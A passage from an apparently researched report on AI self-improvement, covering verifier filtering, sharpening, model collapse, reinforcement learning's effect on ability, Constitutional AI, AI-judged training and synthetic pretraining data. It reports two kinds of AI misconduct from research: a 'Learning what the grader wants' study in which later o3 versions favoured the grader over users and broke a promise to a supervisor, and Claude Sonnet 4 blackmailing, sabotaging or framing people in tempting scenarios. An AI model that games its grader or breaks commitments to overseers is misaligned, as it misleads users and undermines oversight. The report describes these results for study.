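If the judge's mistakes are independent from one round to the next, the odds triple again to 27:7, and 79% of the next set is right. But if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, every wrong answer that survived the first round will survive the second, and the share of right answers stays at 56%. The table gives the percentage of right answers after each round.

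| Round | Perfect verifier | Judge with fresh mistakes | Judge with fixed mistakes | Judge that cannot tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 56 | 56 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 79 | 56 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 30 |

A model that never produces a right answer has odds of zero, which even a perfect verifier cannot raise.

### The generation-verification gap

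Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much real models gain from this kind of filtering. Their generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f),

where f is the model that writes the answers and g is the model that judges them. û_g is the judge's score, w turns scores into a decision about which answers to keep, and J is average accuracy. In the example above, the gap is 56 − 30 = 26 points. A student gains at least this much, minus whatever it loses by reproducing the filtered set imperfectly.

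In the main experiments, each model wrote 128 answers to every grade-school math problem and then scored them itself. The gaps were much smaller than 26 points. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was right 53.2% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own yes-or-no verdicts added 4.1 points. The largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, gained between 2.0 and 6.4 points, depending on how it judged. The smallest, with half a billion, gained almost nothing by any method and often lost accuracy.

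The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, probably because a model without the relevant fact can neither answer the question nor check an answer. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but a model still has to be able to check them, and only the largest benefited from filtering. The 72-billion-weight Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering, while the 7-billion-weight version gained nothing.

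When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for both large and small models. The judge seems to keep making the same mistakes, and a separate test supports that reading. They asked a 72-billion-parameter model to judge each of its answers 64 times, and its verdicts on most answers hardly varied.

Results for pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, support the same conclusion. Over the rounds, the 7-billion-weight model became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. The decline over many attempts persisted when the 72-billion-weight model did the judging, because the smaller model settled on wrong answers that the larger one accepted. It disappeared when the researchers used the known answers instead, so a stronger judge did not remove the need for an outside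 check.

A model can also judge without scoring anything, by taking a vote among its own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the majority answer was more accurate than the average attempt on three test sets, so the vote could serve as a training signal. The method fails on problems where the most common answer is wrong.

### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) accepts this and argues that when a model learns from its own verdicts, the gain is computational. On this account, the model already contains the better answer but has trouble finding it, and training makes it easier to find.

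They call this process sharpening, and define a sharpened model as one that approximately returns

arg max over y of r_self(y | x),

the response y to prompt x that scores highest under the original model's own measure of quality, r_self. The simplest measure is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response.

A model may not produce its most probable response, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins a solution with opening A 60% of the time and opening B 40% of the time. After A, it splits evenly between two endings, so each complete solution has a probability of 0.30. After B, it produces the same ending nine times out of ten, so that solution has a probability of 0.36. A model that always picks the most likely next token will start with A and miss the most likely solution. Sampling many solutions and comparing their total probabilities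 would find it. Once training raises that solution's probability above one half, picking the most likely token at each step is guaranteed to find it too.

The number of samples needed depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage, the average of 1/p, where p is the original model's probability for its best response. A few samples are enough if p is 0.36, but a method that only samples and scores responses may need thousands if p is one in a thousand. They prove that in the worst case the number of samples must grow in proportion to this average, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes need fewer.

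Sharpening makes a model more certain, which helps only if its most certain answers are also its best. In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat generating a single response token by token. But if a model confidently counts the divisors of 360 by multiplying the exponents in its prime factorization, sharpening would make it more confident in the wrong answer, 6.

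### Model collapse

Without a filter, repeated self-training can make a model worse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described *model collapse*, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose variety and accuracy, starting with rare cases. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model writes a thousand texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. If none does, and the successor learns only from those texts, neither it nor any later model trained the same way will mention the disease.

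Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that models do not collapse if real data keep accumulating alongside the synthetic data. The early warnings were based on the assumption that synthetic text would gradually replace real text, but developers don't usually do this. Phi-4's pretraining, for example, combined the two.

Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that verification restores the gains from synthetic data, as the filter example would predict. Unfiltered output can at best preserve the odds of a right answer, and sampling errors erode those odds over time. A check improves the odds whenever it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Verification doesn't automatically protect variety, though, because a student model can become more accurate while forgetting unusual solutions.

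### Must closed self-training degrade?

The most general claim about collapse comes from Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, a paper from January 2026. It argues that a model which improves itself with ever less outside input must eventually degenerate. In its formal model, the training data in round t follow the mixture

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ,

where P is the real distribution of data, Qₜ is the current model's output and αₜ is the share of outside signal. If α stays at 0.1, an ideal learner approaches P, and after 20 rounds only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its original error remains. If α shrinks to zero, nothing pulls the model back towards P. Rare cases drop out, and random errors accumulate from round to round.

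The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the share of outside signal shrinks to zero. The second is that each new model is trained only to match its data, with no separate standard of correctness. The third is that each model fits a finite sample so closely that it loses whatever the sample leaves out.

Most of the successful loops do not meet the first assumption, because Zenil counts simulator results and answers approved by an external verifier as outside signal. AlphaZero had the rules of chess, STaR and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had known answers, and *Absolute Zero* had a code executor. Zenil excludes systems with fixed rules or invariant verifiers from the result, and says that it does not rule out improvement in them.

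The proof therefore has little relevance to self-improvement in mathematics or programming. Zenil replies that open-ended subjects have no perfect verifier, that a learned judge will collapse in the same way as the model it judges, and that a model will exploit a crude fixed check. DeepSeek's experience with judges that models learn to exploit supports the concern. But the formal model has no filtering step, so its results about copying do not apply directly to a model that selects among its answers.

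Loops in which a model judges itself are the closest real test. In the loops that Song and colleagues studied, models improved at first, then stalled, and their outputs became less varied. This is good evidence against indefinite improvement by self-judgement, but the early gains don't fit the stronger claim that such training can only degrade a model. Zenil also uses the data-processing inequality to argue that a closed loop cannot become more intelligent. Huang and colleagues start from the same inequality but reach a different conclusion, because a model can get better at using information it already has.

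Even in the formal model, a shrinking share of outside signal is not enough to cause collapse. If that share, α, falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on towards zero, an ideal learner's remaining error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), which also approaches zero. The degradation comes from the errors that each round of training adds, which Zenil assumes do not get smaller. A developer could reduce them by training on more text each round.

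### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A good verifier prevents collapse, but it may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier. They reasoned that if training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get hundreds of attempts.

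In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested on 821 others. The table shows its scores as percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the share of problems that the model solved in one attempt, but it reduced the share that the model solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families, in programming and in problems that include images. Given enough attempts, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

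A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved. They found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. Luck is an even less likely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

By contrast, a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that the solutions contained reasoning the model could not easily have found alone. Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with games such as Go to the enormous number of possible texts. A language model has to start from what pretraining has made probable, since almost anything else it tries will be nonsense and earn no reward.

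#### Replies from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 does not show that a model has learned nothing new. In a typical run, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model's chance of success is probably already high enough that pass@256 can hardly rise on that problem. With a 2% chance per attempt, it would solve the problem within 256 attempts 99% of the time. Further training on that problem can improve pass@1, but it also concentrates the model's output on a few solutions, which can make it fail at other problems.

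In their own run, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The table from Yue and colleagues also fits this account, since the first 150 steps brought more than four-fifths of the gain in pass@1 but less than a fifth of the loss in pass@256.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that, after ordinary training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Such training has no correct solutions to reinforce, so it has to work by making failed approaches less likely, which makes other approaches more likely.

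Scale may matter as well. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion weights, far more than the models Yue and colleagues tested. They report an initial discovery phase, which widened the range of problems the model could solve, and then a longer phase of sharpening within that range. On this account, both sides of the dispute are partly right. But they describe the discovery phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which leaves open how much of the ability the base model already had.

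A third reply is that much of the new ability seems to come from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. The researchers then added a step in which a teacher wrote solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the student's ability, and repeated the process for three rounds. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models' score. The researchers also chose practice problems of suitable difficulty, so the teacher may not account for the whole gain. Still, a few dozen solutions seem to have helped the student produce correct answers for the verifier to select on problems where it had produced only failures on its own.

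Studies of what changes inside the models mostly support the sceptics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts, but this is a weak test of new ability because 23.5% of its attempts were already correct. The same paper found that longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement in formatting answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

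The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is only about 23%, so most 256-attempt tests would record a failure. Training that raised the rate to one in two would look like a new skill, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally. A high pass@256 is also of little practical use unless something can pick out the right answer from 256 candidates. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests a more useful distinction between preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more frequent and discovering new ones. There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent and can lose rare ones. It also discovers some new ones, but the number depends on model size, the choice of problems and training length.

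### Who did the improving?

When a proof checker supplies the training signal, only one AI is involved. The model writes the proofs, and the checker applies rules that people wrote. If Yue and colleagues are right about a particular training run, most of the ability came from pretraining, and the checker helped make it reliable.

If a person replaced the checker and also accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the resulting set would still be 56% right, and the student would learn the same thing. But a person would have approved every example. That matters for a rule like the Beijing red line, which depends on human approval and assistance.

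A separate judge model acts as a teacher, since its verdicts draw on what it learned in its own training. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew as the judge became larger and shrank as the judged model became larger. Training on a judge's verdicts resembles distillation, except that the judge passes on only its ability to recognise good answers, and the student still has to write them.

A model that judges its own answers best fits the term "self-improvement", but it also has the weakest signal. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu rank signals with formal verifiers at the top and a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom, and find that higher-ranked signals produce stronger self-improvement. A ban that applied only when an AI supplied the judgement would therefore cover the least effective loops and leave out the most effective ones.

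Chen, Wang and Qu instead draw their main distinction between systems that improve against a fixed outside standard and systems that can also change that standard. *Absolute Zero* belongs to the first group because its model chooses the problems but cannot alter the code executor. A model that could rewrite its own tests would belong to the second, even if every test were an ordinary program.

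## When a model grades or labels answers, who is teaching?

When a model grades answers by principles that people wrote, both the people and the model teach the student model. People choose the principles, and the grading model interprets them in each case, sometimes hundreds of thousands of times. The shorter the principles, the more the grading model's own judgement shapes the student. Developers often use this kind of AI feedback to make models safer, so a broad ban on AI improving AI would remove a safety method.

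### From a label to a reward

A reward model learns from preference labels to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, write its loss as

L = −E[ ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ],

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, and E is an average over all the labelled pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability that y_w wins. Suppose a label prefers factorising 360 to listing its divisors, and the reward model scores the two solutions 1.5 and 0.5. It then gives the preferred solution a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. If the label had gone the other way, the loss would be 1.31, and training would move the scores much further.

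Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(p_S ‖ p₀),

where p_S is the student's current probabilities and p₀ its probabilities before this stage. The second term keeps the student from changing too much. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of an answer by e², or about 7.4. A student that used to write the two solutions equally often would end up factorising 88% of the time. A smaller β gives the reward model more influence, including its mistakes.

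The scorer is therefore a model even if people supplied every label. This reward model imitates the choices of whoever labeled the answers, whether people or another model. Because training on AI labels teaches it to imitate another model, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) say in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that such training can be viewed as a form of distillation.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. The researchers started with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful, even with harmful requests, and wrote 16 principles for it to apply.

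In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify anything harmful in its reply, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When they prompt it to rewrite the reply, it advises against hacking. The researchers collected four revisions for each of 182,831 provocative prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

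The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well when asked for a revision without a critique. Those models had apparently already learned what a harmless answer looks like, and the instruction prompted them to write one.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate model chose between them using one of the principles. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers used the separate model's probabilities as labels, which worked much better than recording only the winner. For example, if it gave the first answer a 70% probability, the training target was 0.7 instead of 1.

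"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a single reward model trained on 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. The abstract calls the method "self-improvement" and says that the only human oversight is a list of principles, which is roughly true of the harmlessness training but not of the assistant as a whole.

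Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the AI labels, because the older human labels had often rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers who compared the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal. Too much training also made the assistant preachy, and it began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

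### Claude's part in training Claude

Anthropic's current constitution is much more detailed, with 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens in the 2026 revision, according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Claude uses the document to write conversations, write suitable responses and rank possible responses, all of which can help train future versions. The principles also no longer come only from humans. Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for input on the text, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

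Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effect of having Claude revise the training data it wrote. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The same model then wrote conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, reread each one alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, training reduced it only to 19%.

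People wrote most of the constitution and designed the procedure, but most of the improvement depended on the model applying the text to particular cases. Claude Sonnet 4 was both teacher and student. The teacher answered with access to the relevant section of the constitution, and the student learned to give the same answer without it, so the section played a role similar to the hint in STaR.

Selecting good behaviour was less effective than rewriting the reasons for it. A judge model filtered about 10,000 conversations to keep those in which the assistant resisted temptation. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the company's own reward model worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe this reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

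Researchers now sometimes use Claude models at nearly every stage of such training. For *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents about a constitution's rules, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions the rules applied to, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the student's answers during reinforcement learning. In *Constitutional adapters*, Claude Opus 5 generated and rewrote the training text and also scored its own work.

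### Does AI feedback match human feedback?

Lee and colleagues compared the two directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models. A large model compared pairs of answers to train a much smaller one. The large model saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. If it gave one answer a 0.7 probability of being better in one order and 0.5 in the other, the label was the average, 0.6.

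Human evaluators then compared each student with a baseline model that had not learned from preferences. The figures are percentages.

| Source of the reward | Summaries preferred to the baseline's | Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | Replies judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 64 |
| Human labels | 73 | 64 | 76 |
| Labels from a larger model | 71 | 63 | 88 |
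| Labels from a model of the student's size | 68 | – | – |
| Direct scores from a model of the student's size | 74 | 66 | – |

AI labels worked about as well as human labels for summaries and helpfulness, and better for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much.

A judge of the student's own size agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs of summaries, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. The student trained with the smaller judge was still much better than the baseline, since even an imperfect judge can improve the training signal. People preferred its summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the student trained with the large judge, a difference that was not statistically significant.

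In the last row of the table, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. For helpful replies, the judge and student started from the same checkpoint, which the researchers call strict self-improvement. No stronger model supplied the feedback, although people wrote the instructions for judging. The result comes from a single round of training, so it does not show whether the gain would continue with more rounds.

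Sharma and colleagues suggest that many successes of AI feedback came from using a stronger model to label answers than to write them. Developers often fine-tuned a student on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. For most of the base models tested, the second step brought large gains, often raising the share of answers preferred to a reference model's by more than 10 percentage points. But students trained only on answers written by GPT-4 did as well or better. When GPT-4 provided both the answers and the labels, training on the labels added little or nothing.

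GPT-4 also judged the final test, using the same instructions as for the labels. This should have favoured the students trained on its preferences, which makes the result more convincing. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with a simplified example in which the student's answers rank around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. A teacher that only labels the student's answers can do no more than pick the better of two mediocre ones, when it could have written a good one for the student to learn from.

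The two papers are compatible on summaries. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the baseline had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote. Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback student's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time, so this student had also started from weak examples. The result for helpful replies fits this explanation less well, because the judge was no stronger than the student.

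### A judge that improves with the student

In most of these methods, the judge stays the same while the student improves. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model for both roles, so that training could improve the judge as well. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples of conversation and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the verdicts in the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores matched human rankings.

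The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, and the improved model judged the next round.

| Stage | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length |
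|---|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 65.1% | – | – |
| Judging examples added | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| First self-judged round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| Second self-judged round | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

Without new judging examples, the judge improved by only 3 points over the two rounds, after gaining 13.6 points from the examples based on human rankings. Answers also became more than twice as long, and GPT-4, whose judgements determined the win rate, may have favoured longer answers. In a small blind evaluation, the researchers themselves also judged the later models to be better.

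The gains were smallest in mathematics and reasoning, which suggests that the model mainly learned to use its existing knowledge better. Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to level off in practice. That fits Song and colleagues' finding that the benefit of self-judgement almost disappears within two or three rounds.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version with no written standard. The reward is the log-probability that Huang and colleagues used for sharpening, but each round computes it with the current model instead of the original one. People provide neither principles nor examples of judging, so they can teach the model only through its earlier training and the choice of prompts.

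### Judges' tastes and written rubrics

Chen, Wang and Qu trace the usual argument for AI judges to an early finding that these judges agree with people about 80% of the time. The same research found that judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own answers. Developers can correct for position by swapping the order, and for length by comparing answers of similar length. A judge's preference for its own style is harder to remove, because every answer it rates as good may have that style.

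Chen, Wang and Qu also describe a study of literary translation by nine models. When models revised translations, they mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy of meaning. The revisions made the text more like the revising model's usual writing. A student trained on them could sound more like its teacher without translating much more accurately.

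Some methods make the judge's own answer part of the standard. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights judged answers under a principle as broad as "best for humanity". It first answered the request itself, then criticised the other answers using its own as a reference. Such a broad principle gives very little guidance on a particular request, so most of the standard's content comes from the judge's answer.

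The problem is worse when the judge and student share weights, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study in the survey found that rewards based on a model's confidence give too much credit to mistakes made with high confidence.

Rubrics reduce the judge's freedom by splitting one judgment into several smaller ones. For advice on a minor burn, a judge might check whether the answer recommends cool running water, warns against ice and explains when to see a doctor. An answer that meets two of the three conditions would get two-thirds of the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects without verifiable answers.

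When a person writes the rubric, that person decides what counts as a good answer, and the model judge only checks each item. But Chen, Wang and Qu cite recent work in which models write rubrics nearly as good as experts' and research agents revise their own rubrics over time. If a model writes the rubric and also grades the answers, it sets the standard as well as the grades.

### Learning what the grader wants

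A student can also learn to seek the grader's approval instead of behaving as its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that users preferred double ones. In the opposite set, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

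gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f),

where R is how often the model uses a style f. If the model uses single quotation marks in 80% of programs in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. For the main results, the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, so that styles the model already used very often or very rarely would still count.

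Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leadership and the law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so better absorption of the documents alone does not explain the shift. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests but smaller and mixed on the other two.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted finished tasks. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

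This tendency is not limited to AI feedback. Højmark and colleagues define a grader as any automated process that scores answers, and a student can learn to satisfy unit tests too. With a judge model, the student learns to produce answers that the judge rates highly, so the written principles affect the student only as far as the judge applies them faithfully.

### Who is the teacher?

People are arguably the teachers, because they choose what the judge looks for and can change it. Bai and colleagues made their assistant less preachy by rewriting principles. Yuan and colleagues tried two scoring instructions with the same model, which agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with one and 26.6% with the other. The wording people chose therefore made a large difference, though the lower figure probably reflects many tied scores as well as bad judgement, since random choices would agree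 about half the time.

On the other view, the judge is the teacher because it decides every case. Bai and colleagues used 16 short principles to obtain 182,831 verdicts, and adding more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness of the revised answers. That would be surprising if most of what was taught came from the principles. In Lee and colleagues' summary experiment, the best instructions raised the large judge's agreement with people by only 1.9 points over the simplest ones, while replacing the smallest judge with the largest raised agreement by 15.3 points.

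The second view better describes where the training signal comes from. If changing the judge changes the labels while the instructions stay the same, the difference must come from the judge. People contribute more when they write detailed rubrics or check many of the verdicts, but the model remains a teacher unless they check nearly all of them. The first view is stronger on control. Under the Beijing red line, for example, written principles and a training run that people approved could reasonably count as enough human involvement.

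A ban on all training with AI judgements would rule out the methods that made Anthropic's 2022 assistant less harmful, and could rule out the rewriting that reduced Claude's misbehaviour in 2026. Read literally, it could also cover ordinary training on human feedback, because a reward model scores the answers. Developers could return to human labels for some of this work, but Lee and colleagues estimate that these cost more than ten times as much as AI labels. Bai and colleagues also argue that people will need AI help to supervise systems that match or exceed human abilities.

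An exemption for safety training would be hard to define by purpose. For example, a single reinforcement learning run in *It's Just a Small Weapon* mixed questions about the constitution with mathematics, programming and ordinary chat. Lawmakers could instead base the exemption on what the AI judge assesses, and allow judgments of harm but not of usefulness or correctness. The AI labels in Anthropic's 2022 method would qualify, because people supplied the helpfulness labels. The labels from Yuan and colleagues would not, because their AI judge scored relevance, usefulness and expertise. Claude's current rankings would be difficult to classify, because the constitution used to produce them covers both helpfulness and safety.

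## How much pretraining data do earlier models write or select?

Earlier models wrote about two-fifths or more of the pretraining text for some recent language models, and they often help select the rest. In controlled studies, small models learn faster from a mixture of web pages and machine-written text than from web pages alone. These studies also find that the model writing the text can be much smaller than the model trained on it, so the gains do not look like ordinary distillation from a strong teacher.

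### From raw documents to training text

Pretraining text starts as web pages, PDFs, books and code. In current pipelines, developers can use an earlier model at almost every step of turning these documents into a training set.

The first step is to extract the text, which is hard for PDFs because their words can exist only as an image. For Qwen3, Alibaba's Qwen team used a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL, to read a large number of PDF-like documents, then used Qwen2.5 to clean up the results. This produced trillions of tokens, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes using a vision model to recover text from PDFs for A.X K2, a Korean model.

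Developers then score the text for quality. Running a large model on trillions of tokens would be expensive, so they often have it rate a sample and train a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Meta did this in 2024, using Llama 2 to label the pages that trained the quality filters for Llama 3. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu filter, which rates pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, relies on ratings from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. Developers can also filter for particular subjects. For part of the training set described in *K2-V2* (2025), a small language model picked out code useful for mathematics, logic puzzles and scientific computing.

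Removing duplicates usually requires no language model, because an ordinary program can find matching passages, but harmful text is harder to recognise. The Qwen team used an automated system to label more than 30 trillion of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens for safety, subject and educational value.

A model can also rephrase a page, keeping its information but changing its form, for example by turning an article about bridges into a list of questions and answers. Moonshot AI used rephrasing for Kimi K2, which it pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a reader's notes on the model, explains that Moonshot rewrote factual text one chunk at a time and turned mathematics into text resembling study notes. Translation is similar. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA had a model translate English documents into twelve languages used in India and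 kept the translations that passed a quality check, with people reviewing only a sample.

Finally, models write new material. The Qwen team used three kinds of Qwen2.5 model to produce trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Mellum 2's developers added machine-written code reviews and explanations to its 10.6 trillion pretraining tokens.

Models contribute very little to some synthetic data. NVIDIA inserted random names and states into templates to create questions about whether the opposing sides in a lawsuit come from different US states. The template determines the correct answer, and a Qwen3 model only reworded some of the questions.

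### Amounts and disclosure

According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion weights. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion were code. The developers assembled a mixture of 20 trillion tokens and trained on 17 trillion of them. If all the generated text went into the mixture once, it made up about 40% of the mixture. The report's description of the data does not name the models that generated the text.

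NVIDIA's figures for Nemotron 3 Ultra combine text that models wrote with text that they selected. Quality-filtered web pages and synthetic versions of such pages together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or roughly 9.3 trillion tokens in total. An unknown part of this is human text that the filter kept. The rest of the mixture included more synthetic text, such as practice questions.

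Developers also reuse each other's data. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of which came from NVIDIA's published Nemotron collection. The model therefore benefited from NVIDIA's filtering and rewriting without its developers repeating that work. For A.X K2, the developers generated new text with their own models and with stronger open models built elsewhere.

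Most developers of open models disclose less than this. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 releases against 24 requirements for disclosing how a model was pretrained. A GPT model drafted the scores and both researchers reviewed them. The 27 releases that offered weights but little else met 5.2 requirements on average, and the 14 that also offered data and code met 16.1. Twenty-three of the 27 disclosed the size of the training set, but none adequately disclosed how much of it came from each subject area.

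Disclosure isn't steadily improving either. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in the same model family and found that disclosure scores fell in 11 of 24 cases and rose in only 6. DeepSeek's score dropped from 6 to 3 over several releases. Olmo 3 scored 17, the same as its predecessor, but no longer met the requirement to disclose which other models it depended on. An inspector looking for AI-made training data would need that information.

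A model card, the short document published with a model, can list synthetic data without giving the amount. NVIDIA's (2026) card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning gives the training set's size as more than 20 trillion tokens and its collection method as a hybrid of "Automated, Manually-Collected, Synthetic", but not the synthetic share. By contrast, *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the sizes of five published datasets. The largest, at 8.4 of about 21.6 terabytes, contains reasoning, planning, games and rewritten text.

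Islam and Zaman examined only models with downloadable weights. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a DatologyAI paper, lists two closed models, GPT-5 and Grok, among those whose developers reported substantial use of rephrased text or gains from it, but it gives no amounts for either model.

### How much machine-written text helps

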